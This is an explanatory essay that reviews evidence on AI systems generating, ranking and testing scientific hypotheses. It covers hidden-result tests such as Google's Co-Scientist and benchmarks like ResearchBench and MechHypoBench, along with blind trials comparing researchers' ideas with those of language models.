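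An agent that ran its own experiments would build up a record of its own failures, but it would also have to learn from them. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, which two of them also worked on. In it, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. If these findings hold for newer systems, agents would need a record of failures, but having one would not be enough.

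### Ranking ideas without testing them

Most hypotheses a system generates are wrong, so it has to rank them, and many systems use another language model as the judge. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, reports that models tend to mistake errors for signals and to be too optimistic about mediocre results.

A simple model shows what happens when a weak judge chooses from a long list. Let each idea have a true quality and a judge's score, both following bell curves and measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation ρ between them. If the system picks the idea with the highest score, then

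expected true quality of the chosen idea = ρ × expected highest score

Among 100 ideas, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ, the correlation between score and true quality, is 0.2, the chosen idea will on average be only 0.5 standard deviations better than a random one. Generating 10,000 ideas raises the top score to about 3.9 but the expected true quality to less than 0.8. If ρ is zero, the top score rises just as much but the expected quality does not improve. Estimating ρ requires results from outside the system, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which case applies.

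*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found only nine that complete the whole loop from proposing a hypothesis to revising it. Seven depend on a check that a computer can run, such as executing a program. Physical experiments had validated the loop in only one, a materials system called CAMEO that predates large language models. The survey concludes that without an outside check, the loop is only as reliable as one language model's judgement of another.

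The best reply is to let the language model propose ideas and leave the ranking to data. King recommends separating the two jobs, and Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, shows how to do it when hypotheses take the form of equations. The system works in a loop:

1. The language model proposes equations that might describe, for example, the speed of a chemical reaction.
2. Statistical software calculates the probability of each equation from the experimental data, using Bayes' rule: P(equation | data) ∝ P(equation) × P(data | equation). Flexible equations that could fit almost any data lose out automatically.
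3. The software chooses the next experiment by looking for one on which the leading equations disagree.
4. If even the best equation predicts new results badly, the language model receives the data and proposes more.

The language model's assessment of its own equations therefore doesn't affect their ranking. In three examples that Murphy gives, each after 15 simulated experiments, the system met the accuracy target on two reaction laws and missed it on the third, where it chose a standard type of formula in which the reaction rate levels off, although the true rate kept rising. Bad proposals can be rejected using data, but the system still depends on the model to propose a good one, so the typicality problem remains. The method also requires hypotheses that predict numbers and experiments cheap enough to repeat, and the claim that a bacterium causes ulcers would have met neither condition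 in 1982.

### Two calculations of speed

A faster source of hypotheses does not necessarily make discovery much faster. If generating a hypothesis takes a fraction *f* of the discovery cycle and a model does it *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the share of time a step takes limits how much speeding it up can shorten the whole process. If generating hypotheses takes 10% of the research cycle and becomes instant, the cycle runs 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. A cycle that took a year would take about five weeks less. If generation took half the cycle, making it instant would double the speed.

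The result assumes that the steps happen one after another. Scientists who think about their next hypothesis while an experiment is running would save no time by automating that step. The result also assumes that the rest of the cycle stays the same. An agent that also analysed the data would save more time, while one that produced a thousand hypotheses for people to sort through could save none.

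Choosing better hypotheses can have a much larger effect. If each test succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of tests up to and including the first success is

1·p + 2·(1 − p)·p + 3·(1 − p)²·p + … = 1/p

A laboratory needs 20 tests on average to get one hit if its hit rate is 5%, and five if the rate is 20%. If each cycle of generating and testing a hypothesis takes a year and the laboratory runs the cycles one at a time, the higher hit rate cuts the expected wait from 20 years to five. If generating the hypothesis takes a tenth of each cycle, making that step instant as well would cut the wait only to four and a half years.

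This calculation assumes that the tests are equally long, equally expensive and independent. A laboratory that can run 20 tests at once would save money and equipment with a higher hit rate, but little time. Hypotheses that share a mistaken premise will fail together, which is a real danger if ten suggestions from a model amount to about three ideas. The calculation also assumes that each success is worth as much as before, which would be false if the higher hit rate came from safer ideas.

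The calculation also assumes that the test never gives a wrong answer. Suppose instead that it detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of false ones:

| For every 100 hypotheses tested | If 5% are true | If 20% are true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 4 | 16 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 4.75 | 4 |
| Share of passes that are true | 46% | 80% |
| Tests needed per true hypothesis found | 25 | 6.25 |

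The number of tests per real discovery still falls by a factor of four, and scientists waste less effort following up false results. But the observed hit rate understates the improvement, because it rises only from 8.75% to 20%.

Raising the share of true hypotheses is the hard part. To get from a pool in which 5% are true to a shortlist in which 20% are, a filter must be 4.75 times as likely to keep a true hypothesis as a false one, because the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 1:4. The large saving depends on judging ideas well before testing them, which critics doubt that language models can do. The smaller saving needs only speed, which the models have. Finding out how much time scientists actually save requires measurement.

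### Why cheap checking matters

The cost of a discovery depends on how much it costs to produce and check each candidate as well as on how often candidates succeed:

expected cost per success = (cost of generating + cost of checking) / hit rate

An undiscriminating source of guesses can be useful when checking is cheap, but the guesses have to be good when checking is expensive. To use invented but reasonable figures, if a computer can generate and check a candidate for one cent, even a hit rate of one in 100,000 gives a success for $1,000. If each candidate needs a laboratory test that costs $10,000, a hit rate of 5% gives a success for $200,000.

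In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. It either accepts the proof or identifies the error, often within seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this feedback by attempting large numbers of problems in the proof language Lean. Because proofs can be checked this way, Bisht and colleagues don't dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics. A model can be overconfident and wrong thousands of times with little harm, provided that the checker identifies the one correct attempt.

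*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik, Ada Fang and three colleagues, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In those two fields, generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly, and settles only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik and colleagues describe the evidence for the full loop, in which results lead to a revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal. They envisage scientists choosing the experiments while AI tracks which results bear on which hypotheses.

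If a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, a positive result from the imperfect test in the table raises that chance to 80%, and a negative result lowers it to 5%. Neither result is conclusive. A real experiment can also fail because of contamination, a faulty instrument or a mistaken background assumption. An agent learning from such experiments gets a few ambiguous signals over months, whereas AlphaProof got a great many clear ones.

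Even in mathematics, checking results takes expert work. A group of outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked and simplified the unit-distance proof, and few people have the expertise to do this. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes an automatic filter meant to spare experts from reading invalid solutions while almost never discarding a valid one, since valid solutions to hard problems are rare. A more basic limit, King notes, is that formal proof can establish that a conclusion follows from a model of the world, but not that the model is right.

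In the natural sciences, simulations can test a hypothesis much faster than laboratory work, but only against what the programmers already know or assume. Google DeepMind's GNoME selected 2.2 million possible crystal structures by their calculated stability. By the time the work was published, other researchers had independently made 736 of them. Most of the others had not been tried, so the low number doesn't mean that the rest failed. But in 2024, two materials scientists judged that the great majority of the proposals fell short on novelty, usefulness or feasibility of synthesis.

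Bisht and colleagues conclude that AI will often do more for science by making experiments and simulations faster or more accurate than by producing more candidates to test. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became valuable largely because biologists could use it as a quick first step in determining a structure. Such tools shorten the 90% of the cycle that, in the first speed calculation, would remain even if generating hypotheses took no time.

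## Tests on results hidden from the model

Confirming a new hypothesis can take decades, as Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Testing a system on a hidden result is much quicker. The testers choose a finding they know but the model does not, give the model the question and some background, and check whether its answer matches the finding. The best-known test of this kind used Co-Scientist, Google's multi-agent system for generating and ranking hypotheses.

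### Heads without tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium so that the DNA can enter. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA use phages to spread, travelling from cell to cell in phage-like particles. One family, the cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), has genes for making heads but not tails. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs had nevertheless spread to many species. The answer matters to medicine because cf-PICIs can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

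Experiments in their laboratories solved the puzzle by showing that a bursting cell releases heads packed with cf-PICI DNA but without tails. Outside the cell, these heads pick up loose tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

Penadés and Costa explained how the test came about in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Costa had first asked Co-Scientist an open question about conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. It produced five hypotheses, and checking even the best would have taken many months. Penadés realised they could judge the system immediately by asking about the cf-PICI finding instead. They had kept that work secret until they could file a patent, so Co-Scientist could not have read it. They gave the system one page of background and two published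 papers.

After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different phages and so reach more species. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that this "precisely matched the primary discovery". Penadés says the system got the final picture right and recommended studying two proteins that the team had found to control which tails fit. But when the team asked how the particles would form, it gave an answer he called "crap". He adds that it did not suggest that the heads leave the cell without tails and acquire them outside, which was one of the main new ideas in the team's paper.

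The other hypotheses varied in value. One was that the heads attach to bacteria without any tail, which the team's experiments had already ruled out. Another, that cf-PICIs also spread by conjugation, was new to the team, and they have started to test it. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I.* (2026), a blog post on AI and microbial ecology, says the outputs feel more like research directions than hypotheses, though this may be partly due to how the team reported them.

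### Was the answer already in print?

The papers given to Co-Scientist included one that Penadés's laboratory published in 2023 on how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The team believed at the time that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step looks short, because if cf-PICIs take tails, and each tail fits particular bacteria, then cf-PICIs found in many species probably take many kinds of tail.

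Penadés largely accepts this objection. He describes what the system did as "connecting the dots" rather than thinking of something completely new. But his own team had the same facts for years and did not connect them, because they assumed that burst cells release only complete particles. When the heads failed to transfer any DNA, they blamed the receiving bacteria and tried other strains.

His reply explains why a short step can still be valuable, but it doesn't show that Co-Scientist found the error in the assumption that had misled the team. The system's poor answer to the follow-up question suggests that it may never have accounted for how heads and tails meet, in which case nothing would have led it to reject the idea.

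Results from seven other systems, including OpenAI's deep research and DeepSeek-R1, are better evidence that the step was not trivial. None gave the right answer when given the same material, although Penadés recalls that some proposed a single tail able to enter several species. The comparison was uneven because Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes.

Co-Scientist failed a second hidden-result test. Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria exchange, and they could travel inside phages if they carried a certain short sequence. Penadés asked Co-Scientist why plasmids usually lack this sequence. His laboratory's unpublished answer was that a plasmid does better if it doesn't move too much. Co-Scientist's hypotheses were clever but wrong. Like most of the literature, most treated plasmids as selfish elements that would spread if they could. This is the pull towards the consensus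 that Bisht and colleagues predict. Two tests are too few to estimate how often the system is right, and the success has received far more publicity than the failure.

The comparison between two days and a decade of human work may also overstate the time saved. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) claims that the hypothesis would have saved the team years. Costa guessed on the podcast that having the right idea at the start would have saved six months to a year, because perhaps half of their experiments would have failed instead of 90%.

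### How answers leak

Swanson's hypothesis that fish oil could help treat Raynaud's syndrome would be a useless test today. The training data of current models almost certainly includes it, so a model that proposed it would probably be reproducing a known answer, a problem called leakage.

A model can also find the answer through a search tool. Penadés and Costa asked other systems their question again after posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. At least one system found the preprint, though it still gave the wrong answer. A correct answer taken from the preprint would not have shown that the system could generate the hypothesis itself.

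Testers can also leak the answer through the background material they choose. The people who picked the 2023 paper out of thousands of papers on phages already knew that the answer involved tails. Including it was still reasonable, because any researcher working on the problem would have read it.

Testing a model on an unpublished result is the strongest protection against leakage through training data and search. These tests are small because few laboratories have a finished discovery they are willing to hold back. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, more than any other system. Mathematicians can check a proof even if it differs from their own, whereas Penadés and Costa could recognise a correct answer only because they had already done the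 experiments.

Larger tests use papers published after a model's training data ends. The model may still have seen some of the findings, because many circulate as preprints or conference talks long before a journal publishes them. In a third approach, testers generate new data from a rule they specify, so the answer has never been in print.

### Finding an inspiration and using it

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchBench*, built a test from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later. They assume that most hypotheses combine a background with a few outside ideas, which they call inspirations:

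h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *b* the background and each *i* an inspiration. For Swanson, *b* was the literature on Raynaud's syndrome, and *i* was the finding that fish oil makes blood less viscous. A language model extracted these parts from each paper, taking the inspirations from the works the paper cited. Five doctoral students checked the extractions from 62 of the papers and found major errors in 8%. The benchmark tests three skills separately.

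To test retrieval, the researchers mixed each paper's two or three true inspirations with decoys to make a list of 75 titles and abstracts. The decoys came from closely related topics, the same discipline and other fields. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of 12 models, kept 83% of the true inspirations when it cut the list to 15 and 46% when it cut the list to three. Random choice would keep 20% and 4%.

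Random choice is too easy a standard, though, because the models seldom chose the unrelated decoys. A model that only excluded those decoys and guessed among the remaining papers would find about 11% of the inspirations with its three choices. GPT-4o found about four times as many, so it was doing more than matching topics. But a hypothesis often needs more than one inspiration. If GPT-4o's chances of finding each were independent, it would find both of a pair only about 21% of the time.

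The task is also much easier than a real search because the short list is certain to contain the answer. Keeping the best 4% of a million papers would leave 40,000 to read. The models were weakest at the kind of connection Swanson made. In a sample of 100 retrieval errors, 56 came from judging papers by overlapping words, and 23 came from missing useful work in another discipline that used different terms.

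The composition test gives the model the true inspirations and asks for the hypothesis. The answer gets a score from 0 to 5 for how many of the published hypothesis's key points it contains. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen Plus, averaged 57% of the maximum. An answer that matches two key points but not all of them scores 60%. Half of the errors the researchers examined were missing elements, and about a quarter were superficial combinations of the inspirations.

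The ranking test pairs the published hypothesis with each of 15 alternatives, which language models wrote using wrong or incomplete inspirations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the published hypothesis 82% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, while several models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many favoured whichever hypothesis came first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose a different hypothesis in 92% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order. Even the 82% is hard to interpret, because nobody has tested the alternatives and some of them might be true.

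To check for leakage, Liu and colleagues repeated the tests using only papers published after July 2024, at least nine months after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Its retrieval score fell only from 45.7% to 45.2%, and its composition score from 53.4% to 53.2%. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did not get its scores by remembering the papers. The test has no human baseline, so we don't know whether a specialist would find far more of the inspirations in a list of 75 than GPT-4o did, or fewer. The models also date from 2024, and current models would probably score much higher.

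### Predicting how a study turned out

Asking a model to predict a result makes it easier to compare with people, because everyone gets the same choices. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, presented two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with the result altered. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time, while 171 human experts did so 63% of the time. The models are now obsolete, and the study is mainly of historical interest as an early sign that models could beat specialists at such forecasts. The benchmark tested recognition more than invention, because the correct result was always one of the two options.

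In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas for improving AI systems had worked better in experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on past results and equipped with a paper search was right 77% of the time. On the subset that human experts also attempted, it scored 64% and the experts scored 49%, about the same as guessing. Leading models without this training also did no better than chance. The trained model was right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, which is evidence against the explanation that it had already seen the results. Such predictions could help rank hypotheses, but the model was choosing between ideas that people had written, not generating its own.

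### From observations to mechanisms

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier benchmarks and argues that none fully tests whether a model can explain the process behind realistic data.

TruthHypo, from 2025, has about 2,000 tasks drawn from a database of reported links between biological entities such as genes and diseases. The model must identify how two entities are related, and the test uses recent links to limit leakage. The models tested struggled to produce true hypotheses. But each task supplies the pair and a fixed set of answers, so it resembles the closed search in literature-based discovery.

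HypoBench, also from 2025, asks models to state in their own words the patterns in 194 datasets. Some datasets are real and cover subjects such as deception and persuasion. Others are synthetic, generated from rules the testers wrote, so they know what there is to find. As the synthetic tasks became harder, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the rules. The patterns are mostly ones that predict an outcome rather than explain its cause.

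Xie and colleagues' own benchmark, MechHypoBench, appeared in October 2026 and has 300 tasks. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a mechanism from a published paper, such as molecules gradually blocking the active sites of a catalyst, and write it as equations.
2. They pair it with a real dataset from an unrelated study. The dataset supplies realistic conditions, gaps and groupings, while the equations generate the outcomes, with some noise added.
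3. They replace revealing technical terms with neutral ones and show part of the data to an agent, which analyses them and writes a hypothesis in ordinary language.
4. A separate language model reads only that hypothesis. For pairs of unseen conditions that differ in one respect, it works out whether the hypothesis implies that the outcome rises, falls or stays the same.
5. The score is the share of these implied changes that match the true mechanism.

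This design gives credit for a correct explanation in any wording. It also protects well against leakage, because no paper contains the generated outcomes and the neutral terms make the source hard to recognise. Xie and colleagues put the true mechanism and some deliberately bad hypotheses through the same procedure to provide reference points for the scores.

| Hypothesis scored | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
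|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| General agent using GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, a research system using GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| General agent using Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol clearly learned something from the data, but its hypotheses were far less accurate than a correct description in words. On hard tasks, the other general agents scored lower than a mismatched hypothesis. Missing answers account for some of this. Agents gave no valid answer on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the agent and its settings, and these tasks received the score for no hypothesis.

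Xie and colleagues fitted a simple statistical baseline that models each factor separately, and they called a task easy if the baseline got seven to nine out of ten comparisons right. That was better than every agent's average on the easy tasks. They called a task hard if the baseline got at most four right, usually because the effect of one factor depends on another. The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol beat the baseline on the hard tasks, so it had found some of the interactions that the baseline misses.

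Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant patterns. When the researchers gave two of the agents ready-made summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions, both scored ten percentage points higher but still fell well short of the true mechanism. Telling the agents to keep structured notes on their findings raised their scores by only about two points.

The neutral terms that prevent leakage also remove much of the information a scientist would use. A chemist who knows the data concern a catalyst can immediately think of several ways catalysts fail. The benchmark therefore measures reasoning from data with little help from background knowledge, roughly the reverse of the Co-Scientist test. Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds rated the tasks as clear and coherent, but there are no human scores showing how well scientists would do.

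### Choosing the question

In all these tests, people choose the question. If it comes from a finished study, they know that it has an answer and that existing methods can find it. Working scientists don't know this in advance. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 questions in a field would lead to a discovery, and that a model answers half of those ten correctly. It would score 50% on a test built from those ten. If it had to choose its own questions and couldn't tell which would lead to a discovery, it would succeed 0.5% of the time.

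The single page that Co-Scientist received contained the cf-PICI question and background findings that had taken researchers years to reach. Penadés had the first evidence of these elements around 2010, but Richard Novick, who had discovered the first member of the wider PICI family, advised him not to publish it because other biologists would take the elements for defective phages. The team had to establish that cf-PICIs were a distinct kind of element and occurred in many species before it made sense to ask how elements without tails had spread so far.

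Hidden-result tests can also underrate a model, because they count a hypothesis as correct only if it matches the answer the testers already have. Co-Scientist's suggestion that cf-PICIs spread by conjugation would score zero, but it was the one that gave the team something new to investigate. Penadés and Costa's postdoctoral researchers are now asking the system questions whose answers nobody knows, and they will have to test its hypotheses with experiments.

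## Ideas from models and from scientists compared

Experts who judge each idea on its merits can credit good ideas that a hidden-result test would count as wrong. If they don't know which ideas came from people and which from a model, their scores can also be used to compare the two. But experts usually have to score an idea before anyone knows whether it works.

### A blind trial

Si, Yang and Hashimoto of Stanford University ran the first large comparison of this kind, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each researcher was paid $300 and had ten days to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical reasoning. The writers of the five best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

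The competing proposals came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Software removed near-duplicates, and the agent expanded the remaining ideas into proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons. The lead author, Chenglei Si, also hand-picked a third set of proposals from the agent's output. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from.

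The reviewers gave the researchers' ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the agent's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The agent's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall scores were 4.68 for the researchers, 4.85 for the agent and 5.34 for the hand-picked set, so human selection seems to have helped.

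The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The trial therefore compared researchers' fairly ordinary ideas with the best of thousands generated by a model.

The reviewers also agreed very little. The team split them into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers of finished conference papers reach 66% to 72% on the same measure. A single idea's score is therefore weak evidence of its quality, though averages over about 100 reviews can still reveal a difference between groups.

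### The same ideas carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a follow-up trial in which 43 researchers each carried out an idea from the first trial, randomly assigned within their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human's idea and 24 a model's. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Another 58 reviewers, who again did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews.

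| Average score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the researchers' ideas on all four measures, and ended lower on all four. But when the scores are averaged for each idea, the final differences are small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas more than the researchers', but not that the researchers had better ideas. Neither group's ideas scored well, since an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major AI conference.

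The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea from the model would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The second group could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's plans were impractical. One relied partly on a dataset that did not exist, and six called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

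Luck may explain about half a point of the 1.88-point drop in effectiveness. The 24 model ideas in the follow-up had first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the first trial. High scores that are partly luck tend to fall when different people judge the same thing again.

Both trials covered only prompting methods, which are unusually quick to test, and the model they used is now old. The closest repeat with current models is *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), which tested agents running on six models, four of them released in 2026. Reviewers judged the agents' proposals alongside papers from 2026 and scored the proposals lower on most measures. But they labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the comparison was barely blind. Published papers are also a higher standard than ideas written in ten days.

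### Copied ideas

A reviewer who doesn't know the paper an idea came from will overrate its novelty. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from the Stanford agent, four were examples the Stanford team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, which writes whole papers. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if a large part of the method combined two or three earlier ones without credit.

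Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where the researchers could not be reached. Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper.

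The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it. Checks by the original papers' authors corrected some of this, lowering the score by two points or more in four cases, though authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals for copying in the same way, so it is impossible to say whether 24% is unusually high. The finding does weaken the novelty result of the first Stanford trial, because some of the ideas reviewers scored there had already been published.

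Automatic checks missed most of this. The Stanford agent compares its proposals with existing papers, but this step removes only about 1% of the proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the original, but only 51.3% when it had to search for it. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, as in ordinary literature reviews. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 copies they were tested on.

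### Asking the authors

In June 2026, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reported by far the largest study of scientists' opinions of AI-generated hypotheses. The team, led by James Evans at the University of Chicago, reasoned that the people best placed to judge an idea about a problem are those who have just written a paper on it. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. They left out the main repository for computer science and mathematics, because standard training datasets already include its papers. The study worked as follows:

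1. OpenAI's o3-mini read each paper and extracted the hypotheses that its authors had stated.
2. From the introduction and any section on related work, the same model wrote a short summary of established facts, ending in the puzzle the paper tried to solve.
3. Software compared every sentence of this summary with the authors' hypotheses and rejected the summary if any sentence was too similar. To set the limit, the team had another model paraphrase 1,000 hypotheses 20 times each, and chose a similarity of 0.82, which caught 95% of the paraphrases.
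4. The 26 models proposed hypotheses from the summary and puzzle alone.
5. Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and also rated their willingness to study it.

In the team's worked example, the summary describes how some lenders to the poor make loans to groups and hold every member liable if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more often than similar people repay individual loans. The hidden hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. Nearly all the participating authors accepted the summaries and extracted hypotheses as accurate. The filter hides the answer well, but the models still start with a question that the authors had already found worth asking.

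The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 of them, about 6%, took part. The team excluded those who failed a test of whether they understood the rating scales and removed careless responses, which left 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. They resembled the scientists who did not respond in age, publications, citations and previous work with AI. The team could not check whether the two groups had similar opinions of AI.

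The raters knew that the hypotheses came from AI and rated no human ones, so their scores can't show whether scientists or models have better ideas. The study compares models with people only on the content of their hypotheses, such as how varied the hypotheses are. Most of the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How varied the ideas are

In the first Stanford trial, the agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. New batches contained more and more repeats, so running the agent for longer would have added few new ideas.

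Bao and colleagues found a similar narrowness, but mainly in models that answer immediately. Hypotheses from these models for the same paper were more alike than those from any other group. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses that varied more and were less like those of the other models or the paper's authors. They conclude that reasoning widens the range of hypotheses. But the two groups of models also differed in developer, size and age, so something other than reasoning could explain the result.

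Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off within one model, and got the opposite result. They extracted the main ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they tried to fill.

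Of the human ideas, 12% tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of an existing method or separated two things that others had confused. When the researchers switched on reasoning, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71% in a small Qwen model and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses are in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted kinds of idea. A model that always makes the same kind of proposal could still score as varied on the first measure by connecting a different pair of topics each time. Only two models were tested with reasoning on and off, so the effect of reasoning remains uncertain. The task also encouraged connections, because the models received several papers and were told to look for gaps across them, although the preference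 for connections persisted when the instructions were worded differently.

Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis connected separate lines of work, which can be valuable. But Warren and Marshall's hypothesis challenged an accepted explanation, and a system that mostly looks for connections will propose fewer ideas of that kind.

Null hypotheses were the rarest kind in the Chicago study. Scientists had proposed few in their papers, and each of the 26 models proposed even fewer, including two agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of null results in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also asked the models for "publishable, novel" hypotheses, which could by itself discourage null ones. Repeating the experiment without the word "publishable" would be an easy first check. The scientists' hypotheses also came from finished papers,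 and some scientists may have phrased theirs after seeing the results.

### What the raters preferred

The ratings also show that scientists were more willing to pursue ideas they considered probable. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses rated by the same person, which removed differences in how generous the raters were. An extra point for probability went with a rise of 0.31 points in willingness to study the hypothesis, compared with only 0.12 or 0.13 for an extra point for feasibility or novelty. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

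Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. A rise of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a rise of about 0.13 points in willingness, even between hypotheses with the same quality ratings. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it could also be good judgement. Most of the scientists had just studied the question, so they had evidence for their own hypothesis and the skills and equipment to follow up a similar one. The statistics can't show whether they preferred similar hypotheses for these reasons or out of vanity.

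The study's claim that models do worst in the social sciences has a similar problem. Social scientists rated the models' hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than other scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle in fields with many competing interpretations because there is no consensus to imitate. But social scientists may just be harsher judges. Having scientists in each field also rate some human hypotheses would have settled this. Senior scientists rated the quality of the hypotheses about the same as junior scientists did but were less willing to pursue them, which suggests a difference in attitude.

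### Models as judges

In the first Stanford trial, the team also tested language models as judges. The best model agreed with the reviewers' verdicts 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating scales as the scientists, and the correlation between a model's scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 means that the model's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

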